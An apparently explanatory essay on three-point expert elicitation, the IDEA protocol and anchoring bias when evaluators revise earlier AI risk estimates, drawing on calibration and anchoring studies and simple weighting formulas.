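# Three-point estimates and anchoring in the revision of AI risk assessments

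## What is three-point elicitation, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Expert elicitation means asking knowledgeable people for numerical estimates when measurements are missing or too sparse to settle a question. Conservation scientists use it to forecast the state of a reef, and AI safety researchers use it to estimate how much a model would help an attacker. In one format, three-point elicitation, each person gives a lowest plausible value, then a highest plausible value, then a best estimate. In four-step elicitation, each person also estimates how likely it is that the true value lies between the lowest and highest values.

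People usually turn to these formats when nobody has a good number yet. A team revising an AI risk assessment already has a number in front of it. Suppose an evaluator (a person or team that judges the capabilities or hazards of an AI model) must revise last quarter's estimate of the chance that a criminal group, given a certain model, could write a certain kind of malware. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) suggests putting a question much like this to experts. The old estimate, 20%, is at the top of the file, and the test results since then are more worrying. The evaluator reads the 20%, reads the results and writes 28%. If the top of the file had been blank, the same evaluator might have written 40%.

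The 20% is an anchor, a number seen before a judgement that may draw the judgement towards it. Anchoring is movement towards the anchor beyond what the information in it justifies. Somebody worked out last quarter's figure from evidence, so a sensible evaluator gives it some weight. Suppose the old assessment contained enough evidence to justify coming down from 40% to 35%. Then five of the twelve percentage points between 40% and 28% are ordinary learning, and the other seven are anchoring. In a real case, people see the 28% but not the 40% or the 35%, so anchoring is hard to spot from a single assessment.

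Calibration is agreement between the confidence people state and how often they are right. In an example from *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), someone who gives 80% ranges for ten similar questions is perfectly calibrated if eight of the ranges contain the truth. The hit rate is the share of ranges that contain the truth, so five out of ten is a hit rate of 50%. Overprecision means giving ranges too narrow for the stated confidence. According to *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, by McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, people's 90% ranges typically contain the true value about half the time. An evaluator with that record who is "90% sure" that a task would take an attacker between 12 and 20 hours has roughly even odds of being right.

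Evaluators can easily get a high hit rate by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Hemming, Walshe and colleagues also score the width of the range (informativeness) and the distance of the best estimate from the truth (accuracy). An evaluator can improve on one of these three measures without improving on the others. For example, one who keeps 28% as the best estimate but widens the range from 25–32% to 15–50% has probably reduced some overprecision, but the best estimate is still anchored on the old figure. Evidence that a question format improves calibration therefore doesn't show that it reduces anchoring on an earlier estimate.

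### The questions and their order

In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) give the wording they used in six workshops with 123 experts from medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. The table shows this wording beside the answers of an imaginary evaluator estimating how many hours a skilled attacker would need to build a working exploit with a model's help.

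| Order | Wording | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Realistically, what is the lowest the value could be?" | L | 10 hours |
| 2 | "What is the highest the value could be?" | U | 30 hours |
| 3 | "What is your best guess (the most likely value)?" | B | 16 hours |
| 4 | "How confident are you that the interval you provided contains the truth" | C | 60% |

Three-point elicitation stops after the third question. The fourth asks how confident the person is that the range contains the truth, and Burgman and colleagues accepted only answers between 50% and 100%. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain the 50% minimum in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. A person who is 40% confident in a range is claiming that the truth more probably lies outside it, and in their experience people who write such a figure rarely believe that. The guide also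 defends the word "realistically", because without it, or "plausible", people tend to give limits that carry no information, such as 0 and 1 for a probability.

Hemming and colleagues also give a reason for asking for the extremes first. They say it makes people consider evidence for unusually low and high values and keeps them from anchoring on their own best estimate, a point they credit to Morgan and Henrion's 1990 book *Uncertainty*, a guide to handling uncertainty in risk and policy analysis. In the exploit example, an evaluator who writes 16 hours first may then stretch a little each way, to 13 and 20, and stop as soon as the figures look tolerable. If the evaluator has to start with the lowest value, they must first imagine what would make the job quick (published code for a similar flaw, say) and then what would make it slow, before settling on something in between. The "outside-in"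 procedure that other researchers describe in *Characterising Uncertainty in Expert Assessments* starts even further out, with absolute limits that the expert is 100% sure of. It then moves to realistic limits with a stated degree of sureness, and ends with the most plausible value.

The four-step version comes from Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), who changed who sets the confidence level in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*. In the three-point procedure they compared it with, the researcher assigns a level, such as 80%, and the expert has to find limits that match. In the four-step procedure, the expert chooses the limits and then states how confident they are in them. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found the four-step procedure more likely to reduce overconfidence.

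"Three-point" and "three-step" therefore do not always mean the same thing. Hemming and colleagues reserve their three-step format for the probability of a single event, with no confidence level. The expert gives a lowest probability, then a highest probability, then a best guess. They dropped the fourth question, about confidence, because experts struggle to give a probability about a probability ("how sure are you that the chance is between 15% and 40%?"). *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes the same order of questions for the probability that a social-science finding would replicate.

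Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, argue that the meaning of the outer figures in such a case depends on whether the probability can stand for a frequency. If the question is how many of 100 comparable criminal groups would succeed, the bounds can mark percentiles of the expert's belief about that number. If the question is whether a single attack will happen, critics can fairly object that the bounds have no operational definition, because no later observation would show that "between 15% and 40%" was wrong. Hanea and colleagues would still ask for bounds on one-off events, because doing so makes people think about how things could turn out otherwise, but they would use only the best estimate in further calculations. They call the idea that bounds improve that best estimate a "sensible but insufficiently tested intuition". This gives AI evaluators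 a practical reason to ask about a frequency wherever that is honest, since all four steps can be applied to a question such as "Of 100 groups with this access, how many would produce working malware within a year?"

The term "best estimate" is also ambiguous. Burgman and colleagues describe it as the most likely value, which is the mode. Hemming and colleagues leave it undefined, so one expert may give a mode and another a median or a mean. These differ when the distribution is lopsided. The imaginary evaluator's range extends 6 hours below the best estimate of 16 and 14 hours above it, so someone with those beliefs would probably put the mean above 16. A team comparing this quarter's best estimate with last quarter's should know that both use the same definition, or it may record a change in the model's capability when only the interpretation of "best" has changed.

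### The IDEA protocol

Both formats are part of the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a structured method for groups. It began with requests from the Australian government for better biosecurity decisions, and its developers later tested the full protocol in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, started in 2011. Murray and colleagues have since applied it to AI-enabled cyber attacks, though they list the best guess before the bounds.

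The protocol has two rounds of private estimates with a discussion between them. A coordinator recruits a varied group, ideally 10 to 20 people, and makes sure they understand the questions. In Round 1 each person answers without talking to the other participants about the exercise. The project team then plots everyone's figures on one chart under code names. In the discussion a facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the value so high or so low. Participants don't have to reach agreement. They then give a second private answer, and the analyst averages the group's lower bounds, best estimates and upper bounds separately.

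In the guide's worked example, six participants estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish, a coral predator, that a survey would find on one part of the Great Barrier Reef. In Round 1, five of them answered 0.50 or less, but the sixth gave a figure so large that the group average was 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, close to the 0.14 that the survey found. A published comment from a discussion about the same reef suggests how such outliers can arise. One participant said that an answer of 60 had been a mistake and replaced it with 0.6. Here, seeing other people's numbers mainly exposed an error. In other cases, a person who moves towards the group in Round 2 may be learning from it or anchoring on it, and we can't tell which from the revised figure alone.

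IDEA also includes a precaution against anchoring on numbers from outside the group. Hemming and colleagues warn that experts may anchor on background information, including irrelevant quantities in it, and advise handing it out only after Round 1. In the reef study, they included past data and trends only where these were already public and the question would have been unclear without them.

Round 1 of IDEA comes close to what an AI evaluator with an earlier estimate on file would need, but it doesn't prevent participants from looking at that estimate. They must not consult each other, yet the guide tells them that they can and should speak to anyone else they like and use every relevant source, which would include last quarter's assessment. A safety team using IDEA would have to add its own rule that nobody opens the old file until the first answers are in.

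### Putting ranges on one footing

When people choose their own confidence levels, their ranges are not directly comparable. One evaluator's range may carry 60% confidence and another's 95%. The analyst therefore rescales each range to a common level, usually 80% or 90%, and Hemming and colleagues do it by simple proportion. With L, B, U and C as in the table and S for the target level:

new lower bound = B − (B − L) × S/C

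new upper bound = B + (U − B) × S/C

For the evaluator who answered 10, 30 and 16 hours with 60% confidence, a target of 80% makes S/C 80/60, or 1.33. The best estimate stays at 16 hours, and each bound's distance from it is multiplied by 1.33. The lower bound's distance grows from 6 hours to 8, which moves the bound from 10 hours to 8. The upper bound's distance grows from 14 hours to 18.7, which moves the bound from 30 hours to 34.7.

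Suppose a colleague has given 6, 40 and 16 hours, with 100% confidence. The colleague looks far less certain, with a range of 34 hours compared with 20. After rescaling to 80%, the colleague's range runs from 8 to 35.2 hours, and the two hold almost the same view. Without rescaling, they could waste half an hour discussing a disagreement that was only about how to fill in the form.

Proportional scaling is a convenience and may not match what a person believes. It can also produce impossible bounds. For example, someone who gives a lowest value of 2 and a best estimate of 10, with 50% confidence, gets a new lower bound of −2.8, which the analyst cuts off at zero. The method also assumes that confidence grows in proportion to the width of the range. If the evaluator's belief tailed off on each side like half of a bell curve, going from 60% to 80% confidence would mean multiplying the distance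 from the best estimate to each bound by about 1.52 instead of 1.33, and the bounds would be about 6.9 and 37.3 hours. Hemming and colleagues reply that the rescaled ranges are mainly for comparing views during the discussion, that fitted curves make little difference to the charts, and that anyone who dislikes the adjusted range can change it in Round 2.

That answer is fair for the discussion. It is weaker when researchers compute hit rates from the rescaled ranges, as they did in the reef study, because a true value of 36 hours would count as a miss under one assumption and a hit under the other. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, which reuses the reef data, describes the rescaling as necessary for calculating a hit rate but also as adding noise to an already noisy process. Small differences in hit rate between four-step studies therefore deserve some caution.

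### Three ingredients and two kinds of anchor

The remedy proposed for AI evaluators is to have each of them write down a lowest, a highest and a best estimate before seeing any earlier assessment. This combines three practices that a team could adopt separately:

- **Giving a range.** The evaluator reads the old 20%, writes 28%, and adds "between 20% and 40%".
- **Giving the bounds before the best estimate.** The evaluator still reads the old 20%, but has to write the 20% and the 40% before choosing a figure between them.
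- **Committing before exposure.** The evaluator writes everything down while the old file is closed, then opens it and decides whether to revise.

The parts differ in how much work they add. Asking for two extra numbers takes little time for one question, but a risk model may have dozens of parameters, each needing estimates at several levels of AI capability. Changing the order of the questions adds no work if the team is already asking for bounds. Keeping the old file closed adds no questions, but someone has to control access to it, and evaluators work for a while without information that may be good. A trial of the whole package could show that it helps without showing which part to keep. No known experiment tests the whole package on AI evaluators, so the case for it has to rely on separate studies of the parts, most of which involved other kinds of people making other kinds of judgments.

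Those studies need careful reading, because the usual argument for asking about the bounds first concerns a different anchor from the one in the evaluator's file. Morgan and Henrion's point, as Hemming and colleagues use it, is about people who anchor on their own best estimate and are therefore expected to give too narrow a range around it. Because that estimate does not exist until the person produces it, asking for it last keeps them from anchoring on it while they set the bounds.

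An evaluator who has read last quarter's 20% before the first question can anchor on it when choosing the lowest value, the highest value and the best estimate. The resulting range could have a reasonable width but be in the wrong place. Thinking hard about extremes might reduce the anchoring by bringing to mind evidence that the earlier assessment left out, but that is a separate hypothesis and needs its own test. Of the three practices, only keeping the file closed removes the number itself, and it does so fully only for an evaluator who has never seen it, since someone who wrote last quarter's assessment may well remember the 20%.

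## Why does an earlier estimate pull a later one, and when is that a mistake?

An old risk assessment contains at least some evidence about the risk, but the best-known demonstration of anchoring used a number that had no bearing on the answer. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asking whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. The participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

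People can also supply the anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 through 8. The median estimate was 2,250 when the problem was written as 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 when the numbers were in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then extrapolated too cautiously. An evaluator who doesn't look at the previous assessment could similarly anchor on the first test result of the day.

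### Measuring the pull

The usual measure is the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (mean estimate after the high anchor − mean estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose two groups of evaluators get the same test results, but one group sees an earlier estimate of 5% and the other sees 45%. Their own estimates average 14% and 26%, respectively. These averages differ by 12 points and the anchors by 40, so the anchoring index is 12/40, or 0.3. On average, each extra point in the earlier estimate added 0.3 of a point to the new one. An index of 0 would mean that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 would mean that the groups ended up as far apart as their anchors. In the wheel of fortune experiment, the median estimates differed by 20 points and the anchors by 55, so the index was about 0.36.

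Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, added a group that gave estimates without an anchor, and set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers. Such a group shows how far each anchor moved the estimates. If evaluators who saw no earlier figure had a mean of 16%, the low anchor moved people by only 2 points and the high anchor by 10. The index is a measure for groups. Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, drew on more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that scores of individual susceptibility are unreliable, so a team shouldn't use them to pick out supposedly immune evaluators.

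*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found an average gap of 0.825 standard deviations between high-anchor and low-anchor groups. The effect stayed large after a correction for extensive publication bias, but it was weak or absent for numbers that people only happened to see. An evaluator who revises last quarter's figure compares the new evidence with it directly, so the task is closer to the experiments with large effects. The size of the effect also varies with the task. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for something, found a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had reported.

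Anchoring affects experts too. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, found that irrelevant numbers strongly affected doctors' risk judgments, and that making the doctors accountable for their answers didn't reduce the effect. Their treatment choices, though, were the same after low and high anchors. A biased risk estimate may therefore leave the decision unchanged, but the bias still matters to an AI safety team that enters its estimate into a risk model as a number.

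### What causes anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. In *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) explain that a person decides whether the true value is above or below the anchor, then moves in that direction in steps until a value seems reasonable. Because a range of values usually seems reasonable, they stop at the edge of that range nearest the anchor. An evaluator who starts from 20% and would find anything between 28% and 60% plausible therefore writes 28%. Epley and Gilovich reported this early stopping in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), for anchors that people had come up with themselves.

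If anchoring works like this, asking for bounds could help. To find the highest realistic value, the evaluator has to go past 28% and continue until the values stop being plausible. They can then pick a best estimate from the whole range. But they may also stop too early on the way to each bound, which would make the range too narrow and too close to 20%.

The adjustment account does not easily explain anchoring when the anchor is already plausible. Strack and Mussweiler point out in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* that a person can only adjust to the edge of the plausible range from outside it. Yet Northcraft and Neale found anchoring when they showed people listing prices between $65,900 and $83,900, any of which could have been right, for a house actually listed at $74,900. Most earlier estimates of AI risk are also plausible.

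Time pressure allows a more direct test. If people move away from the anchor step by step, those with less time should end up closer to it. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing hints of about half or twice the true length. Estimates were 1,567 km longer on average after high hints than after low ones. The gap was 1,629 km for people with a two-minute limit and 1,507 km for people without one, a difference that could easily be chance. In another study, 368 people saw an example answer before giving their own. Those with a seven-second limit answered in 4.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.9 seconds for those without one, and showed no stronger anchoring. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure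 and anchoring was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.045 to 0.086).

The other two studies are weaker evidence because neither produced the ordinary anchoring effect that time pressure was supposed to strengthen. One used a visual scale, on which people moved too far from the anchors, and the other used a choice between two answers. But the two studies that did produce strong anchoring also showed no effect of time pressure. Röseler and colleagues suggest dropping the idea that people adjust in only one direction, and propose that people move away from the anchor and then partly back.

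Simmons and colleagues had already found a reason for such backtracking. They give the example of someone who sees the figure 500,000 and then guesses that a buffalo has 520,000 hairs. On learning that accuracy is rewarded, that person might worry that they have adjusted too far or in the wrong direction. In their experiments, motivating people to be accurate moved them further from an anchor only when they knew which direction to adjust. An evaluator whose new test results are clearly more worrying knows to raise the risk estimate, so more effort may help. If the results are mixed, the same effort could bring the estimate back towards the old figure.

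Strack and Mussweiler attribute the bias to what people recall. They argue that a person who compares a quantity with an anchor first imagines that the anchor is correct and looks for facts that fit. Those facts are still fresh when the person makes the estimate. An evaluator who reads 20% might think of attacks that failed, while one who reads 60% might think of attacks that worked. Strack and Mussweiler asked 32 students to compare one dimension of the Brandenburg Gate or Cologne Cathedral with a high or low number and then to estimate either the same dimension or another one. When the dimension stayed the same, the estimates of the high and low groups differed by 1.75 standard deviations. When it changed, for example from height to width, the gap was only 0.24, which suggests that the number alone does not explain the bias.

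This account gives the strongest reason to ask about bounds. If evaluators have read an estimate of 20% and must say how high the chance could realistically be, they have to look for evidence that doesn't fit 20%. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, found that anchoring shrank when they prompted people to think about how an item differed from the anchor. Prompts to think about similarities had no effect, presumably because people were already thinking about them. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) describes Soll and Klayman's related suggestion that people draw on a wider range of evidence when they produce a lower and an upper bound separately.

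In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) did not reproduce one of the central findings behind the selective recall theory, which Röseler and colleagues regard as falsified. Chapman and Johnson's remedy could still work even if the theory is false, since a reminder of contrary evidence might reduce anchoring whatever causes it.

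Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons give a simpler explanation in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*. People dislike giving answers that feel extreme, and an anchor makes distant values feel extreme. In seven studies with 5,279 participants, the researchers changed what felt extreme without giving people new information. In one study, people predicted the total points in basketball games after seeing an expert's prediction, and the last digit of their phone number determined how far from it they could move. Among those who could move by at most 6 points, 44% moved by 6, compared with 57% who moved by 6 or more among those who could move by up to 15. Anyone who wanted to move by 6 or more could have moved by 6 under either limit, but 6 felt more extreme when it was the maximum.

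Their last study is the closest to a question about bounds. Lewis and colleagues let people give any answer they liked, but first asked whether the number of hits in a baseball game would be within a certain distance of the expert prediction. The phone number again set the distance. People who had considered a distance of 1 hit then moved 2.82 hits from the prediction on average, and people who had considered 9 hits moved 4.03. By analogy, an evaluator who reads 20% and writes bounds of 15% and 30% may feel that 28% is far from 20%, but may feel that it is close after writing bounds of 5% and 70%. Bounds could therefore weaken the pull or strengthen it, depending on their width. The analogy is loose, because the researchers chose the distances and centred them on the anchor, whereas an evaluator chooses both bounds.

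Anchors may also work by changing how people use the response scale, without changing their beliefs. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, 1,000 pounds may seem a reasonable weight for a giraffe until someone mentions 15 pounds, and then it sounds like a lot. The person pictures the same giraffe but gives a smaller number. If anchors work this way, a low earlier estimate would shift all three answers in a three-point elicitation, because the evaluator gives them on the same scale. Asking for the lowest value first might add another low number for comparison. A different unit, such as hours of an attacker's work instead of a probability, would be the better remedy.

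Scale distortion probably doesn't fully explain anchoring. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, anchors still affected estimates after twelve intervening questions about other values on the same scale, and the number people had considered just before the estimate had little influence. Lewis and colleagues add that distortion doesn't easily explain anchoring among experts who know the scale well.

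None of these explanations excludes the others. Simmons and colleagues argue that selective recall and adjustment can both contribute to the same effect, and Lewis and colleagues also allow for several causes. If an experiment finds no benefit from asking for bounds, two opposing effects could therefore have cancelled out. For example, the question might bring contrary evidence to mind, but a narrow range might make acting on that evidence feel too bold.

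### When moving towards the earlier estimate is right

The expert predictions in the basketball and baseball studies came from betting markets with a good record. A participant who moved 4 hits away from such a prediction probably did worse than one who moved 2.8, even though the second looks more anchored. An earlier risk assessment can also contain evidence that the new evaluator doesn't have, and ignoring that evidence is a mistake too.

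How much weight should it get? Suppose that neither estimate tends to be too high or too low, and that the two errors are independent, so that a mistake in one says nothing about a mistake in the other. The evaluator puts a weight w on the earlier estimate and the rest on their own:

revised estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × earlier estimate

The variance of an estimate's error is the square of its standard deviation, which is roughly the size of a typical error. For independent errors, the variance of the revised estimate is:

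revised variance = (1 − w)² × own variance + w² × earlier variance

To find the w that makes this as small as possible, we set its derivative to zero, which gives w × earlier variance = (1 − w) × own variance. Solving for w:

w = own variance / (own variance + earlier variance)

The earlier estimate deserves more weight when the evaluator's own is less reliable. Suppose the evaluator's own estimate is 30%, the earlier one was 10%, and both have a standard deviation of 10 points. Then w is 100/200, or one half, and the best answer is 20%. Its typical error is about 7.1 points, compared with 10 for either estimate alone. An observer could easily mistake the move from 30% to 20% for a bad case of anchoring.

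That calculation assumes that the true value has not changed. If the model or the attackers have changed since the earlier assessment, an old figure that was right at the time may now be wrong. Suppose the true value has drifted since then, as likely up as down, with a standard deviation of 20 points. As an estimate of today's value, the old figure now has a variance of 100 + 400 = 500. The best weight on the old figure falls to 100/600, or one sixth, and the best estimate is 26.7%.

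The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for different weights on the earlier estimate.

| Weight on the earlier estimate | Revised estimate | Typical error without drift | Typical error with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1/6 | 26.7% | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| 0.3 | 24% | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| 1/2 | 20% | 7.1 | 12.2 |
| 1 | 10% | 10.0 | 22.4 |

If everyone gives the earlier estimate the same weight w, raising it by 10 points raises the revised estimates by 10 × w, so the anchoring index equals w. The row for 0.3 therefore corresponds to the index of 0.3 in the first example. That index would be pure error if the anchors had come from a wheel of fortune. Here it would be too low without drift, since the best weight is one half, and too high with drift, though the evaluator would still do slightly better than by ignoring the earlier estimate. In this model, seeing the earlier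 estimate makes people less accurate only if they give it more than twice the best weight, which with drift means more than one third.

Drift can also have a direction. If the evaluator has good reason to expect that a risk has risen by about 15 percentage points since the last assessment, they should first update the old 10% to 25% and then apply the weight. With the same uncertainty about the drift, the new estimate becomes 29.2%. Skipping this step makes the estimate too low on average, even with the right weight.

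Shared evidence changes the weight as well. Two evaluators who rely on the same flawed test will tend to be wrong in the same direction, so their errors are no longer independent. The formula then needs the covariance, which measures how far the errors move together:

w = (own variance − covariance) / (own variance + earlier variance − 2 × covariance)

If the errors in the two assessments have a correlation of 0.5, their covariance is 50. In the example with undirected drift, w falls from one sixth to one tenth and the best answer is 28%. Without drift, w stays at one half because the two estimates are equally reliable. But the typical error is 8.7 points instead of 7.1, so agreement between the estimates is a weaker reason for confidence.

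In an extreme case, the new estimate already uses all the evidence behind the old one. Suppose the earlier evaluator calculated a success rate from 50 test runs, and the new evaluator has those 50 runs plus 50 more of the same kind. The rate over all 100 runs already includes the old results, so the earlier estimate should get no additional weight. Moving the new rate towards the old one would count the first 50 runs twice. Evaluators who see both the old figure and the evidence behind it can easily make this mistake.

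In practice, evaluators don't know the variances. They have to judge how reliable their own estimate is, and overprecision will distort that judgment. In the example without drift, an evaluator who thinks their standard deviation is 5 points when it is really 10 will give the earlier estimate a weight of 25/125, or one fifth, and answer 26% instead of 20%. Röseler and colleagues note that studies of advice-taking typically find that people give too little weight to what others tell them. So the same team might give an earlier figure too much weight in one assessment and too little in the next.

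A team testing a remedy for anchoring should therefore measure how close the revised estimates come to the truth, as well as how far they move towards the earlier figure. A procedure that got every evaluator to ignore the old 10% would reduce the anchoring index to zero, but if the risk had not drifted, it would also raise their typical error from 7.1 points to 10.

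## Do separate low and high estimates improve calibration, and does their order matter?

People tend to give wider ranges when asked for the low and high ends separately than when asked for both at once. Soll and Klayman showed this in 2004 by asking for the same range in three formats, which *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* also describes. In the first, people gave both ends of an 80% range together, such as two dates between which they were 80% sure an event happened. In the second, they separately gave a date they were 90% sure was too early and a date they were 90% sure was too late. The third added a middle date, which they thought equally likely to be too early or too late.

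These formats should all produce the same range. Someone who is 90% sure that an event happened after 1780 and 90% sure that it happened before 1850 leaves a 10% chance on each side, so the remaining 80% lies between the two dates. But Soll and Klayman's participants gave different ranges in different formats. When they gave the range in a single answer, their overconfidence (stated confidence minus hit rate) was about 40 percentage points, so an 80% range contained the truth only about 40% of the time. In the best of the three formats, overconfidence was under 20 points. The separate bounds may not explain all of the improvement, since the third format also made people think about the middle.

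If the second question helps because it brings out more evidence, as Soll and Klayman suggest, it should help most when a different person answers it. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, had one group give both ends of a range, a second only the lower bound and a third only the upper bound. The bounds from separate groups were further apart than those from people who gave both. Ordinary disagreement between individuals doesn't explain this, because it would move some bounds outwards and others inwards. A safety team could copy this by having one evaluator write all the lowest values and another all the highest, but then neither would have a complete estimate of their own to revise later.

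### Who sets the confidence level

Teigen and Jørgensen also found less overprecision when people gave a range and then said how confident they were in it than when they had to produce a range for a fixed confidence level such as 90%. A likely reason is that people pay little attention to the level. Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, asked people, mostly psychology students, about quantities they had probably never come across, such as the area of Singapore. About 35% of the ranges contained the truth, both in two experiments that asked for 50% ranges and in two later ones that asked for 90% ranges. In both cases, the average upper bound was three to five times the lower bound. The participants were different and the lists of questions weren't identical, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the 90% ranges should have been much wider than the 50% ranges.

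If people write roughly the same range whatever confidence level the researcher names, their calibration depends mainly on that level. This would explain why Budescu and Du (2007) found that 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges were about right and 50% ranges were too wide. An evaluator asked for a 90% range for the hours an exploit would take may write 10 to 30 because those figures feel reasonable. When asked afterwards how sure they are of that range, the same evaluator may say 60%, which describes what they know much better.

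The four-step procedure includes that question. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested it in three studies, with 21, 24 and 34 experts. When the ranges were rescaled to 80% confidence, 68.1% of them contained the truth. That is about 12 points of overconfidence, much better than the roughly 40 points researchers usually find for 90% ranges, though some of the improvement could come from the lower target or from easier questions. The comparison within the studies is more informative, and it showed a medium-sized advantage for the four-step procedure over the three-point procedure with an assigned confidence level.

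Both procedures asked for a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess in the same order, so neither the bounds nor their position can explain the advantage. The fourth question may therefore account for much of the improvement usually credited to the bounds. This conclusion is tentative because the comparison involved at most 79 experts and no group gave only a best estimate.

Part of the benefit also comes from arithmetic. The evaluator was 60% sure of a range of 10 to 30 hours, which becomes 8 to 34.7 hours when the analyst rescales it to 80%. The wider range will contain the truth more often, although the evaluator hasn't thought about the problem any differently. It is still useful as an input to a risk model. But rescaling never moves the best estimate, so it can't correct for anchoring there.

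A team that leaves out the fourth question should at least give a confidence level for the bounds, because nobody can calculate the calibration of a "lowest plausible value" unless the evaluator says what probability counts as plausible.

### Best estimate first or last

If people anchor on their own best estimate, writing it first should make their ranges miss the truth more often. Block and Harper tested this prediction and found the opposite. They compared people who gave only a range with people who first wrote their own best estimate and people who first saw somebody else's. The table gives the percentage of ranges that contained the truth, for unfamiliar quantities only.

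| Experiment | Target | Range only | Own best estimate first | Another person's estimate first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 34.6 | 46.1 | – |
| 3 | 50% | – | 41.7 | 26.8 |
| 4 | 50% | 35.0 | 46.7 | 32.9 |
| 5 | 90% | 34.5 | 43.8 | – |
| 6, no self-rating | 90% | 34.8 | 45.2 | 30.8 |
| 6, with self-rating | 90% | 34.4 | 39.6 | 35.2 |

People who wrote down their own best estimate first did better in every experiment that had a range-only group, usually by about 10 points. They were still very overconfident when the target was 90%. In Experiment 5, another group of 40 people was asked to keep a best guess in mind without writing it down. Their hit rate was 35.0%, the same as the range-only group's, so the benefit seems to come from writing the estimate down.

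Block and Harper suspected that writing down a guess makes people notice how little they know. In half of Experiment 6, participants rated their ability to estimate each quantity on a ten-point scale before giving the range. The average rating was 3.5 for people who had just written their own estimate, 4.3 for people with no estimate in front of them, and 5.1 for people who had just read someone else's. These ratings fit the explanation, but they don't show that lower self-ratings caused the wider ranges.

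The people who read someone else's estimate are the most like an evaluator with an old assessment on file. They felt more capable, but their ranges contained the truth no more often than those of people who had seen nothing. The number they read also drew the middle of their ranges towards it, even though they were free to ignore it and gave only a low and a high figure. The correlation between that number and the middle of the range was about 0.4 in the experiments with 50% ranges and 0.53 in Experiment 6 (calculated on logarithms, because the quantities varied so much in size).

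These experiments don't quite test the order of the questions, because the comparison group never gave a best estimate. The difference may be small in practice, since people who give their best estimate last also choose their bounds without having written one. They know the question is coming and may already have an answer in mind, but Experiment 5 suggests that this makes no difference. So Block and Harper's results give some reason to expect that asking for the best estimate first would produce better ranges, which is the reverse of the IDEA protocol's advice.

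Bruza, Welsh and colleagues (2011), in *Does anchoring cause overconfidence only in experts?*, got a similar result with 307 psychology students who gave 80% ranges for questions about Australian football and general knowledge. Ranges were wider when a best guess came first. The typical width rose from 11.0% of the true value to 17.6% among students who knew little about football, and from 4.1% to 7.4% among those who knew more. Bruza and colleagues suggest that people may widen their ranges to make room for the best guess, rather than because they have more insight into their own ignorance. For example, someone who thinks in round hundreds might give a range of 100 to 200. If they first write 200 as their best guess, that number is already in use, so they move the upper bound to 300.

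That explanation should apply less to experts, who use more precise numbers, and Bruza and colleagues think the less knowledgeable students did widen their ranges more. But a standard analysis of variance showed no such difference, which appeared only in a test they designed for these data. They also cite a 2008 study by Heywood-Smith, Welsh and Begg in which a best guess made the ranges narrower. In their third experiment, Soll and Klayman asked for the middle value before, between or after the two bounds, and its position made no difference to hit rates.

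The most thorough test of the order is *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, in which Mandel and colleagues ran three online experiments with Canadian and American adults and analysed the answers of 550 people. Everybody answered 18 questions with a percentage. Six were general-knowledge questions, such as what percentage of an adult's bones are in the head. The other twelve were about people who took part in the survey, so nobody could look up the answers. Six of these asked what share had done something, such as petting a cat in the last three days, and six asked what share had answered a factual question correctly. One group gave a best estimate first, then a lowest value, a highest value and their confidence in the range, while the other group gave the best estimate last.

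The order had no significant effect on the width of the ranges, people's confidence in them or the hit rates after rescaling to 80%. The hit rates in the three experiments were 65%, 67% and 62%, far enough below 80% that a better procedure had plenty of room to reduce overprecision. These results contradict the idea that writing down a best estimate makes ranges too narrow, and they don't reproduce the benefit that Block and Harper found from writing it first.

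Mandel and colleagues then measured how far the best estimates were from the truth. If thinking about the extremes brings more evidence to mind, people who give the bounds first should give more accurate best estimates. They tested this for three types of question in each of three experiments, and eight of the nine tests showed no significant effect. The exception was the second experiment's questions about how many people had answered correctly.

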